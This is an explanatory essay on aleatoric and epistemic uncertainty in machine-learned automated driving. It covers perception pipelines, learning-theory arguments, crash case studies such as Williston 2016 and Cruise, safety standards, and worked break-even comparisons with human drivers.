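# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine-learned driving, and the comparison with human drivers

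## How a learned car sees and predicts, and the two kinds of uncertainty

In automated driving, a computer controls a road vehicle. The systems now on public roads depend heavily on machine learning, in which engineers fit a large mathematical model, usually a neural network, to recorded examples instead of writing rules by hand. Such a vehicle faces two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin *alea*, a game of dice, comes from chance and noise and remains however much the system learns. Epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek word for knowledge, comes from gaps in what the system has learned, which more or better data could fill. According to a long-standing argument, the two together make learned vehicles riskier than human drivers. Judging that argument requires some understanding of how the car gets from camera images to braking.

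### One scene, from sensor to brake

Suppose a van is standing at the kerb at dusk. A car approaches at 50 km/h, and a person steps out from behind the van into the car's lane.

The first step is sensing, and companies disagree about how many kinds of sensor a car needs. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, uses three. Lidar measures three-dimensional shape by timing the return of laser pulses. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), cameras add information that lidar lacks, such as the wording of signs and the colour of traffic lights, while radar tracks speed and works in heavy rain, fog and dust. Tesla's robotaxis use only cameras. Cameras work less well at dusk, and Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes a custom chip that cleans up noisy low-light images using successive frames.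 Lidar supplies its own light, so dusk hardly affects it, but the van blocks the view of both lidar and cameras.

Perception is the part of the system that finds and classifies objects in the sensor data. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Harakeh and colleagues, 2020) describes detectors that can give each object in each frame a probability of belonging to a class such as "pedestrian", and a box around it with a margin of error. In the first frames of the dusk scene, only a shoulder and part of a leg are visible at the van's edge, so the probability may well fall below the level at which the system reports an object.

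Once the car detects something, tracking links the detections across frames into a single moving object with a direction and a speed. Prediction then estimates where that object will go, typically over the next several seconds. *Behavioral Intention Prediction in Driving Scenes* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) separates three tasks that researchers often treat as one: forecasting a path, forecasting an action (a pedestrian will cross), and inferring an intention (she means to cross). An intention precedes the action, so inferring it gives the earliest warning. While the van hides the pedestrian, the car cannot infer her intention and loses that warning.

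Planning uses this information to choose the car's path and speed, and control turns the plan into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. At 50 km/h the car covers about seven metres in half a second, so a delay at any stage means it travels further before responding. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said of a similar case, an object appearing from behind a parked car, that "milliseconds really matter."

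### Which steps the car learns

Perception is learned almost everywhere. In 2020, Feng and colleagues already called deep learning the de facto approach to object detection, and Fang and colleagues found it dominant in intention prediction too. Planning relied on hand-written rules the longest. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) dates Tesla's change to 2024, when version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of rules with a single network that turns camera input into vehicle controls.

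The modular system is the opposite design to that network. It keeps perception, prediction and planning as separate parts, each with its own objective, and joins them through interfaces that engineers specify. This makes it possible to find where a fault occurred, but errors in one module can carry through to the next. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives the example of a misclassified traffic light that leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026) points out that modules also often pass on only selected descriptors, such as position and velocity, so information about uncertainty can be lost. If the detector gives the shape by the van a 55% chance of being a person, and the interface has no field for that probability, the planner receives either a definite pedestrian or an empty road.

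In end-to-end training, engineers score the final driving output and use the error to adjust every earlier stage at once. In principle, the network can then keep any information that helps it drive, including faint evidence of a person, even if no one designed a way to represent it. But if the network misses a pedestrian, it is much harder to find where that information was lost. In a system with separate modules, engineers can check whether the perception output includes everything they know is in the scene.

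The two approaches differ less in practice than in marketing. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) complain in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that the term "end-to-end" has become overloaded, since many systems under that name keep structured internal maps and object lists. Waymo's design is a hybrid. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a fast component that fuses the sensor data, a slower vision-language model for rare and puzzling scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead, and a decoder that uses the output of both to predict other road users and generate the car's path. Error signals pass through all three during training. A separate layer then checks each proposed path before the car follows it. Waymo executive Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not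 meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are betting that it is wrong.

### Would more knowledge shrink it?

The two kinds of uncertainty differ in whether more knowledge could reduce them. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an accelerating car. If the same force is applied to the car many times, it will reach slightly different speeds because of small effects that nobody can pin down. This uncertainty is aleatoric. If the car's mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kg, that uncertainty is epistemic, and weighing the car would remove it. Badings and colleagues add that "irreducible" only ever means that nobody can realistically obtain the missing knowledge, and that what counts as realistic is open to argument. For a vehicle, it helps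 to treat the sensors as fixed and define aleatoric uncertainty as whatever remains however much the system learns. A thermal camera might resolve the shape beside the van, but a car without one cannot get the same information by learning more.

In perception, aleatoric uncertainty comes from poor sensor data. Feng and colleagues mention a distant object that returns only a few lidar points, and a camera at night. The grainy patch at the edge of the van could be a sleeve or a wing mirror, and if the pixels are equally compatible with both, training on more images will not help the detector tell which it is. Their example of epistemic uncertainty is an object absent from the training data, such as the motorised tricycle, which is common in Asian cities but very rare in Western Europe. A detector trained on European streets may misjudge one even in a perfectly sharp image, and training it on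 more pictures of tricycles would help.

Prediction has its own version of each. A person waits at the kerb and glances up the road. She may step out or she may not, and people who look and stand exactly like her do both. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, who describe the safety case behind a BMW system, class the unpredictable appearance of a pedestrian in the lane as aleatoric for the same reason: collecting more data does not make it happen less. The epistemic counterpart is behaviour that the training data leave out. Most of the datasets in Fang and colleagues' survey label a pedestrian's intention only as crossing or not crossing, and research on near-crashes is thin. A model trained on such labels has little to go on when someone starts across, freezes and turns back. Richer data would narrow that gap. (Whether anyone can cleanly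 separate the two kinds inside a real network is disputed.)

Epistemic uncertainty grows with distribution shift, the difference between the situations in a model's training data and those it meets on the road. The shift can come from the world, as with the tricycle, or, less obviously, from the car's own driving. Engineers often begin by training a network to copy recorded human drivers, who seldom drift far out of lane. Guan and colleagues explain that after a small error the car is in a position that good drivers rarely occupy, so the data contain few examples of how to recover, and the next error is likely to be larger. Developers respond by adding artificial disturbances to the training examples, or by following imitation with trial and error in simulation that concentrates on rare and dangerous events.

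These problems are more worrying because the car's stated confidence does not always fall in situations beyond what it has learned. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the system is right. When a well-calibrated detector assigns a probability of 0.8 to its identifications, about 80% of them are correct. Engineers measure calibration on a particular set of test scenes, and good calibration there is little evidence of good calibration in other kinds of scenes. If they compute it over only the objects a detector reports, the measurement also leaves out anyone the detector missed.

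### Risk, misses and false alarms

Werling and colleagues use the usual engineering definition of risk as expected harm, which is the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by its severity, added up over the outcomes. A car can therefore reduce its risk without reducing its uncertainty. If it slows to 25 km/h beside the van, it still can't detect whether anyone is behind the van, but it has more time to stop and hits less hard if it fails to.

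Perception can make two kinds of error. In a missed detection, the system fails to report an object that is present, which in the dusk scene means braking late or not at all. In a false alarm, it reports something that is not there, which can mean braking hard when the road ahead is empty and another car is close behind. For a single detector, lowering the confidence needed for a report reduces misses but increases false alarms.

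Extra sensors loosen the trade, and Werling and colleagues work through an example that contains both kinds of uncertainty. Three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) each look for a pedestrian, and the car brakes if at least two of them report one. One sensor's false alarm then cannot trigger the brakes, and one sensor's miss cannot prevent braking. In 1,000 test encounters the sensors miss the pedestrian zero times, once and twice respectively. Whether a sensor misses on a given occasion is chance, hence aleatoric. Its true miss rate is a fixed but unknown number, hence epistemic, and a clean record over 1,000 trials does not establish a rate of zero. Allowing for this, they estimate the three rates at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The system fails when at least two sensors miss, so

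p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃,

which comes to about 1.1 in 100,000. To reach the same estimate by testing the whole car as a sealed box, they would need about 100,000 successful stops without a single failure, a hundred times the data.

The saving depends on the assumption, made only for a first analysis, that the sensors fail independently. The van is a good reason to doubt this assumption, because it hides the person from the camera and the lidar at the same time. If one encounter in 10,000 defeated two sensors at once, those encounters alone would make the failure rate about nine times the calculated figure.

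### Who is responsible, and where

The consequences of a miss also depend on whether a person is watching the road. Driver assistance steers and brakes while a person supervises and stands ready to take over, whereas an automated driving system does the whole driving task without supervision. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets the standard scale, from Level 0 (no sustained automation) to Level 5 (automation everywhere, in all conditions), and uses "automated driving system" only for Levels 3 to 5. At Level 3, a person must still take over when the system signals, while a Level 4 system needs no human fallback within the conditions it is designed for.

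Whether a system counts as driver assistance or automated driving depends more on who is responsible for the driving than on how much the car can do. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can carry out an entire urban trip, but it counts as driver assistance because the driver remains responsible and must be ready to intervene at any moment. Waymo's taxis operate at Level 4. Werling and colleagues explain why this difference changes the engineering. A lane-keeping aid that fails gently once in 1,000 hours may be acceptable, because the driver will most likely correct it. From Level 3 upwards, the system can largely no longer count on that correction, so safety depends more on the components that detect danger and react to it.

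Every system below Level 5 also has an operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours its developer designed it for. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which Werling and colleagues describe, works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, where pedestrians rarely step out from between parked vans. A narrow domain limits epistemic uncertainty because the training data have fewer situations to cover. It also complicates comparison with human drivers, because a car that drives only on easy roads should crash less often than people who drive on all roads.

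### Riskier than whom?

"Human driver" could mean at least three different drivers. The average driver is a statistical composite of everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) compares the company with this driver, using human crash rates in the same areas over the same period, regardless of fault. The attentive driver is sober and watching the road. Researchers represent this driver with a reference driver model, a mathematical account of how someone paying attention would respond in a given conflict. The careful and competent driver is a higher standard, which regulators tend to favour. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted a regulation in June 2026 requiring automated systems to match or exceed a competent human driver.

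The three drivers would respond differently in the dusk scene. The average driver may be looking elsewhere when the person appears. The attentive driver sees her at once and brakes hard, perhaps too late. The careful and competent driver has already slowed down because someone might be behind the van. A learned car could do much better than the average driver and still do worse than the careful and competent one.

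The claim at issue is that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and above all a learned system's tendency to miss a pedestrian without signalling any uncertainty, give an automated vehicle a higher risk of harm than a human driver on the same roads in the same conditions. Evidence that learned systems fail in strange ways supports only the claim that these uncertainties create risk. Showing that the risk is higher than a human driver's requires a human benchmark, and the answer may depend on which benchmark is used.

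## The argument from learning theory that learned drivers carry extra risk

The theoretical case for extra risk starts from a definition of safety from outside computing. In *Safe Design*, the philosopher of technology Hansson (2006) imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable boat. The calculated chance of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars for each life they are likely to save. Hansson would fit them anyway, because the calculation might be wrong, and without lifeboats the passengers would then have no protection.

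The example depends on decision theory's distinction between risk and uncertainty. A gambler at a roulette table faces risk, because he knows the odds but not where the ball will land. Choosing between two dinner parties involves uncertainty, because the odds are unknown and the person may not even be able to list what could happen. Almost every engineering decision involves some uncertainty. Hansson mentions drivers who got better brakes and responded by driving faster or braking later. No designer could have put a meaningful probability on that response in advance.

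In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) collected 24 safety principles from the engineering literature and argued that the distinction between risk and uncertainty explains much about them. Lifeboats, for example, barely change the calculated risk, but they matter a great deal if the calculation is wrong. Varshney (2016) applied the idea to learned systems in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, and Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) extended it to self-driving cars in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*. They define safety as minimising both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful outcomes. An outcome is harmful only if the severity of its effect on people passes some threshold. Risk is again expected harm, and epistemic uncertainty covers cases where nobody knows the probabilities well enough to calculate it.

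This definition makes the extra-risk argument easier to make than it looks. If two cars have the same expected harm but engineers understand one much less well, the definition counts that car as less safe, even if it never crashes more often than the other. (Varshney and Alemzadeh acknowledge that some decision theorists would express all uncertainty as probability, which would make the two cars equally safe.) But ignorance about learned cars supports the claim that they do more harm than human drivers only if that ignorance leads to crashes.

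### What training minimises

Varshney states the problem in the standard notation of statistical learning. Let X be an input, such as the camera image of the van at dusk, and Y the correct answer, such as whether a person is there. A model h turns an image x into a prediction h(x), and a loss function L sets the penalty for predicting h(x) when the truth is y. The model's true risk is its average penalty over everything it could meet, with each case weighted by how often it occurs:

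R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)] = ∫∫ L(h(x), y) f(x, y) dy dx

Here f is the probability density of images and answers in the world. Nobody knows f, so nobody can calculate R(h). Engineers have m recorded examples instead, and they look for the model with the lowest average penalty on those:

Rₑₘₚ(h) = (1/m) Σᵢ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This is empirical risk minimisation, the founding principle of modern statistical machine learning. It is justified by a result related to the law of large numbers. If the examples are independent draws from f, the empirical risk approaches the true risk as m grows, and if the family of models is suitably limited, this happens for every model in it at once. A very flexible model trained on too few examples may do little more than memorise them, so engineers also restrict or penalise complexity.

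R(h) is "risk" only in a limited sense, because the penalty usually measures prediction error rather than injury. The penalty can be the same for missing a pedestrian on the far pavement as for missing one directly ahead. Varshney points out that a penalty reflecting harm to people would have to depend on the situation x as well as on the prediction and the truth. *When and How Severely* (2026) makes a similar point about driving models that combine vision, language and action. Two kinds of disturbance can cause the same average error in the planned path but carry different risk if one produces mostly mild failures and the other mostly severe ones.

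### Where the averages stop helping

The mathematical guarantee fails under distribution shift, because a model trained in one kind of traffic and used in another has minimised its average loss only for the first. Statisticians have techniques for correcting this mismatch, but they require some knowledge of how the two distributions differ. Varshney warns that engineers sometimes cannot even find out what distribution their samples came from.

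A training set drawn from the right distribution can still contain almost no examples from large regions of the input space. Suppose one frame in ten million shows a person carrying a mattress across the road. A training set of ten million randomly chosen frames has about a 37% chance of containing none. Failing on every such frame would also raise the average error rate by only one in ten million, so minimizing average error does almost nothing to prevent these failures. The model's response to such a frame then depends on its inductive bias, the built-in preferences that determine how a given kind of model generalizes between and beyond its examples. Those preferences may happen to suit people carrying mattresses, but the training data provide little or no evidence that they do.

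Varshney's remaining worry is that a deployed system faces a finite number of cases, so its actual record can be much worse than its true risk. The person stepping out from behind the van is exposed to only one of those cases. If the best possible model has a true failure rate of 1%, it still has nearly a 10% chance of failing at least once in ten trials, and its failure rate over those ten would then be at least ten times its true rate.

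This is the weakest of the arguments against learned cars in particular, because a pedestrian also gets one trial with each human driver, and the human crash rate is also an average. Varshney was thinking of what he calls Type A applications, such as medical diagnosis and prison sentencing, where errors are serious and the system makes few predictions. He contrasts them with Type B applications, such as choosing the top story on a news site, where errors are trivial and engineers can test on millions of clicks. Errors in driving are serious, as in Type A, but driving has something like the scale of Type B. Waymo's cars have covered more than 200 million miles, which is enough to measure many kinds of average quite well but helps much less with situations that almost never appear in the data. Varshney and Alemzadeh say that in systems like self-driving cars the space of possible outcomes is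 too large for training samples to give even mild coverage.

One remedy they suggest is to plan for the worst plausible case instead of the average one. Let θ stand for whatever is unknown, for instance which mix of traffic the car will meet, and let R*(θ) be the lowest risk any model could achieve if θ were known. Engineers then choose the model h that minimises

max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R*(θ)]

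This adds a statistical safety margin, like designing a bridge to carry twice its expected load. It usually reduces average performance somewhat, and it protects only against the values of θ that somebody thought to include, which may not cover a case like the mattress.

### Confidence far from the data

Varshney and Alemzadeh explain why the usual measure of a model's uncertainty can fail in just the cases where the car needs it. This limits the obvious defence of having the car drive cautiously whenever measured uncertainty is high.

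A classifier divides its inputs with a decision boundary, here between "person" and "no person", and assigns low confidence to inputs near it. This makes sense where training examples are plentiful, because the boundary runs through the zone where people and other objects look alike, so inputs near it really are ambiguous. In regions with no examples, the boundary's position reflects only the model's inductive bias, and distance from it is almost meaningless as a measure of confidence.

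A toy detector, invented for illustration, makes the problem concrete. It judges a shape only by r, the ratio of its height to its width, and has learned that people are tall and narrow. Its probability that a shape is a person is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(r − 1.5)))

At r = 1.5, on the boundary, p is 50%. Suppose someone crosses the road pushing a long, low handcart, and the combined shape has a ratio of 0.3. No training example had a ratio below 0.5. The formula gives p = 0.8%, so the detector assigns a probability of more than 99% to nobody being there. That figure comes entirely from extending the curve into a region with no training data. Real networks use far more features, but they also have to extrapolate when an input falls outside their training data.

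This weakens a standard safety device, the reject option, which lets a model decline to answer and pass the case to a person. A reject option triggered by low confidence would miss the handcart. Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend sending every rare combination of features for human inspection, whatever the stated confidence, but they concede that this works only when there is time. A car deciding in milliseconds can only use something like a train's dead man's switch, which stops the machine. It also needs a way to recognise rare combinations. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes proposals for a separate check that looks for inputs unlike the training data. The learning theory does not predict how well such checks work, so they have to be tested in experiments.

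### The white truck in Florida

Varshney and Alemzadeh's example from the road is a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. They write that a self-driving car failed to brake for a truck under extremely rare circumstances, with a high, white trailer positioned across the road under a bright sky. They mistakenly write that the truck driver died. The official report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), states that the crash killed the driver of the car, a Tesla Model S, and left the truck driver unhurt. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, also records fatal injuries to the Tesla driver. The car was not self-driving but was running Autopilot, a driver assistance system.

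The truck was turning left across the Tesla's side of a divided highway. The Tesla hit the trailer at 74 mph (119 km/h) and passed under it, which tore off the car's roof. Neither the driver nor the car had braked. The collision warning did not sound, and investigators found nothing in the recorded data to indicate that the system had identified the truck. The case fits the argument very well because it was a missed detection with no sign of doubt.

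The crash is a much weaker example of a learned model failing on something rare. *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (Grigorescu, Cocias and colleagues, 2019) calls the circumstances a "Black Swan" and attributes the crash to misclassification. But the NTSB concluded that Tesla had not designed the system to identify crossing traffic. NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers and found that none had designed its automatic braking, up to the 2016 model year, to respond to vehicles crossing the car's path. On a test track, neither a Tesla nor a comparable Mercedes responded effectively to such vehicles. The trailer's white paint may have made it harder to detect, but the system would probably have missed a trailer of another colour too. The engineers knew about the limitation. Tesla's manual told owners to use the steering function only on highways with entry and exit ramps,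 but the car let this driver use it on a road with ordinary junctions.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield combined with the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It calculated that each driver could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to the other. Autopilot had been active for 37 minutes of the Tesla's 41-minute trip, and it detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. The NTSB also faulted the design for letting him disengage for so long. Because the crash involved a partially automated system and an inattentive supervisor, it provides little evidence about how a fully automated car would compare with a person who is watching the road.

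### Why a person might do better

The theory so far does not cover human drivers. Its guarantee for learned models has gaps, but people come with no guarantee either. Concluding that a learned model drives worse than a person therefore requires further premises.

The most intuitive argument is that people fill gaps in their training with general knowledge. In The Gradient's *Are Self-Driving Cars Really Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2021), the AI researcher Steve Shwartz gives the example of a driver who sees a ball roll into the street and looks out for a child running after it, without having been taught this at driving school. Shwartz argued that nobody knew how to build such common sense into a computer, so developers would have to anticipate every odd situation, and there might be a billion of them. Burton and McDermid (2023) argue more formally in *Closing the gaps* that when decisions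 pass from a person to a machine, the machine lacks the person's contextual understanding, and no written specification fully replaces it.

The premise is plausible but dated. The vision-language model in Waymo's cars is meant to supply this kind of general knowledge. A fleet also pools its experience. If something happens once in 600,000 miles, roughly a lifetime's driving for some people, a fleet that has covered 200 million miles will have met it over 300 times. Shwartz himself limits the claim by operating domain. A shuttle that runs along one street at walking pace meets far fewer surprises than a taxi serving a whole city in all weathers, and it can do little damage when it meets one.

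The next premise is that people tend to notice when they do not understand a situation. A driver who cannot make out the shape beside the van may feel uneasy and slow down. The toy detector in the handcart example gives the rest of the car no sign of uncertainty to respond to. The premise holds only for drivers who are paying attention, since someone looking at a phone feels no doubt about the pedestrian either. Researchers have to measure how often attentive drivers actually slow down for what they cannot see.

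Finally, human drivers each make their own mistakes, while cars running the same software share the same flaws. This difference does not by itself raise the expected number of crashes. If 1,000 human drivers each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of some dangerous blind spot, and 1,000 identical cars have a one-in-1,000 chance that all of them have it, the expected number of dangerous drivers is one in both cases. The actual number will nearly always be between zero and four for the people, but either zero or 1,000 for the cars. Sharing software therefore widens the range of outcomes, which makes the fleet less safe on Möller and Hansson's definition, but it does not increase the expected danger.

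Copying the same software to every car also lets a manufacturer fix a flaw across the whole fleet with one update. In September 2016, about four and a half months after the Williston crash, Tesla sent its whole fleet an update that shortened the time drivers could keep their hands off the wheel before a warning. No one can update a country's human drivers that way. The benefit depends on someone finding the flaw before it has done much damage, and fleets have had defects that repeated from car to car.

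### Cummings's version

Missy Cummings, an engineer and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, put the case more bluntly in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2023. She argues that the networks in cars, like those behind chatbots, make statistical guesses from past data without understanding the situation. In her view, they therefore lack judgment under uncertainty, by which she means the ability to choose a sensible action on incomplete information and to tell whether an estimate is good enough to act on. She also argues that automation moves human error from the driver at the end of the chain of events to the programmer at the beginning, where it is hidden and harder to correct.

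Her best example is a crash in June 2022 involving Cruise, then Waymo's main rival in robotaxis. A Cruise car began a left turn across traffic, then braked hard and stopped in the middle of the intersection. It had predicted that an oncoming car would turn, although that car was going too fast to make the turn. The oncoming car went straight and hit it, injuring people in both cars. In March 2023 another Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. The company said that a model had estimated the position of the bus's rear using the dimensions of a normal bus, and that the system had rejected lidar data showing the correct position.

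The bus crash complicates Cummings's argument a little, because the car had the information it needed but relied too much on a learned guess and too little on a direct measurement. Engineers can fix that without giving the car anything like human understanding. Cummings also concludes that a model that was adequate when it was released can become inadequate while its code stays the same, because the relation between its inputs and the correct outputs changes as new kinds of bus, scooter and roadworks appear. This practical conclusion withstands most objections to her account of what networks can do.

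Her claim that such models cannot assess their own estimates is stronger than her examples support. They show that particular systems acted badly on particular guesses. People misjudge left turns too, and a list of robotaxi crashes doesn't show how often human drivers would have crashed in the same places. She makes one comparison, that self-driving cars are involved in rear-end collisions at roughly twice the human rate, but such rates depend heavily on which cars, years and human drivers are compared.

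### Noise that both drivers face

The argument so far has been about epistemic uncertainty. It does not extend easily to aleatoric uncertainty, which human drivers face too. Glare off a wet road affects a person as well as a camera, and neither driver can know for certain whether a woman waiting at the kerb will step out. Such noise creates risk for everyone on the road, and it makes the learned car riskier than a human driver only if the two differ in some other way.

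A car may face more ambiguity than a person in the same scene if its cameras pick up less than human eyes do in low light. A car with lidar could easily face less, since it measures shape at dusk better than a person can.

Extra risk can also come from what the planner does with an estimate. Suppose 5% of people who stand at the kerb in a certain way step into the road. A driver who bears this in mind eases off the accelerator. A planner that receives only the most likely prediction, that the person will wait, drives past without slowing every time. In 1,000 encounters, about 50 people will step out in front of a car that made no allowance for them. The chance of someone stepping out is the same in both cases, so the extra danger comes from treating a 95% estimate as a certainty. Burton and McDermid add that uncertainty can accumulate as it passes from one component to the next, until the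 car's behaviour changes suddenly for no visible reason. Cruise's abrupt stop in the intersection looks like a failure of this general kind.

### Unknown hazardous scenarios

The older car safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a software bug, on the assumption that the car is safe if everything works as intended. This is a bad assumption for a learned detector. Grigorescu and colleagues note that under ISO 26262, engineers should specify a component's behaviour fully and check the component against that specification, but a neural network has a training set instead of a specification. The network can reproduce its training set faithfully and still miss the handcart, without any fault in the system.

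ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards that arise without any fault. Its introduction lists the inability to perceive the environment correctly as one cause, and singles out systems that use machine learning. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers can deal with a known hazardous scenario by redesigning the car or narrowing its operating domain, but for unknown ones they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low. The standard also covers driver assistance, and one of its example hazards is a driver who stops paying attention to a Level 2 system, which is close to what happened at Williston. ISO lists the document as due for revision.

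An unknown hazardous scenario is like an empty region in the training data, except that the developers don't know the scenario exists. Gansch and Adee (2023), two researchers at Bosch, call this ontological uncertainty in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*. They illustrate it with a universe that seems to contain two planets. Imprecise knowledge of how each planet's mass is distributed is ordinary epistemic uncertainty, and better measurements reduce it. A third planet that nobody suspected is a source of ontological uncertainty, because the model doesn't include it. In the terms used here, both kinds are epistemic because more knowledge would remove them, but they need different remedies. Gansch and Adee doubt that engineers can design a car in advance to tolerate ontological uncertainty, and have more confidence in monitoring the fleet in service.

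Burton and McDermid complain that ISO 21448 gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for the unknown part, and they think some unknown triggers will inevitably remain in any complex system. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), however, in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, find a worked example for automatic emergency braking in an annex to the standard. It requires that the system brake without cause no more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. The human figure is the distance all vehicles drive in a year divided by the number of such collisions. Applied to higher levels of automation, the same reasoning requires more test driving than anyone could carry out. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the proposed shortcuts and found none that could fully replace driving on real roads.

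### How bad would the rare scenes have to be?

A worked example helps to show how much weight the argument can bear. Its numbers are illustrative and come from no fleet. Suppose rare scenes make up 0.5% of all miles. Human drivers crash 3 times per million ordinary miles and 30 times per million rare miles, so their overall rate per million miles is

0.995 × 3 + 0.005 × 30 = 3.135

The learned car is very good at ordinary driving and crashes 0.5 times per million ordinary miles, which contributes 0.4975 to its overall rate. For the two overall rates to be equal, its rate in rare scenes would have to be

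(3.135 − 0.4975) / 0.005 = 527.5 per million rare miles

or about 17.6 times the human rate in the same scenes. A car that was ten times worse than people whenever something unusual happened would still crash about 36% less often overall.

In general, if q is the share of rare miles, hₒ and hᵣ are the human crash rates in ordinary and rare scenes, and cₒ is the car's rate in ordinary ones, then the car breaks even when it is worse than people in rare scenes by a factor of

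1 + (1 − q)(hₒ − cₒ) / (q hᵣ)

The answer is very sensitive to the inputs. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Assumption changed | Times worse than humans in rare scenes at break-even |
|---|---|
| None | 17.6 |
| Rare scenes are 0.1% of miles | 84 |
| Rare scenes are 2% of miles | 5.1 |
| The car crashes 2 times per million ordinary miles | 7.6 |
| A crash in a rare scene does ten times the harm of an ordinary one | 2.7 |

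Crash severity matters most for the extra-risk argument. A crash count gives a scraped bumper and a dead pedestrian the same weight, much as an abstract loss function does. If rare scenes are 2% of miles and crashes in them do ten times the harm, the car does more total harm than human drivers once it is 1.4 times worse in those scenes.

Ordinary test driving reveals little about a car's crash rate in rare scenes, because only about 500 of every 100,000 miles are driven in them. Even a car that crashes at the break-even rate of 527.5 per million rare-scene miles has a 77% chance of driving 100,000 miles without a rare-scene crash. To be 95% confident that a car's rare-scene rate is below break-even, developers would need about 1.1 million miles of ordinary driving without a rare-scene crash. To be equally confident that it matches human drivers in those scenes, they would need about 20 million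 such miles.

An overall improvement can also hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. In the example, the car that is ten times worse in rare scenes causes 1.5 rare-scene crashes per million miles, against 0.15 for human drivers, while preventing about 2.5 ordinary ones. If the ordinary crashes mostly dent cars and the rare ones mostly involve people on foot, pedestrians are hit more often while drivers have fewer minor crashes. Varshney's warning that averages do not protect the individual case is most convincing here, because the average does not show that pedestrians are worse off.

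Learning theory gives good reasons to expect a learned car to do worse in rare scenes than in ordinary ones, and to distrust any estimate of its crash rate in rare scenes that is based on ordinary miles. But it doesn't give a value for that rate or predict how people perform in the same scenes. The largest driverless fleet crashes less often per mile than human drivers do, which is compatible with its being either many times worse than they are in rare scenes or better.

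## How a network measures its own uncertainty

Poor performance in rare scenes would matter less if a car could recognise such scenes and slow down. To do that, it needs an estimate of its own uncertainty, but an ordinary neural network gives little indication of it. A network that estimates the distance to the van outputs one figure, such as 22 metres, with no margin of error. A classifier outputs a probability, but as the handcart example showed, that probability can be close to certainty where there are no training data. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) estimated both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in one network, and much of the current practice in computer vision is based on it.

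### A second output for the error

Kendall and Gal gave the network a second output. Alongside its estimate ŷ of, say, the distance to whatever a pixel shows, the network outputs a variance σ², meaning how widely the true value tends to scatter around estimates like this one. Nobody labels the training images with correct variances. The network learns them through its loss function, which for a true distance y is

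L = (y − ŷ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

The first term divides the squared error by the variance, so a large variance reduces the penalty for a mistake. The second term increases with the variance, so the network can't avoid all penalties by predicting a large variance for every input.

Suppose an estimate is off by 2 metres. With natural logarithms, the loss is 2.0 if the network predicted a variance of 1, and 2.3 if it predicted 100. The loss is lowest, at about 1.2, for a variance of 4, which is the squared error. The network can't predict its error on any one image, so the variance it learns is roughly the average squared error over images it can't distinguish. If grainy dusk images always leave distances uncertain by a couple of metres, collecting more of them would not reduce the variance, which is why it counts as aleatoric.

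In Kendall and Gal's depth images, the learned variance was high for distant objects, for reflective surfaces, and along edges where one object hides another, such as the rear of the van. Predicting the variance takes almost no extra computing, because one run of the network produces both the depth estimate and its variance. But both come from the same learned weights, so in an unfamiliar scene both are extrapolations. Feng and colleagues also report poor calibration from direct outputs of this kind.

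### Disagreement between networks

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which of many possible networks is right. The training images are usually compatible with many settings of a network's weights, and those settings can give different answers in a new scene. The ideal Bayesian solution is to average the answers from every possible setting, weighting each by how well the data support that setting. Nobody can calculate that average for a network with millions of weights, so engineers approximate it with a handful of sampled settings.

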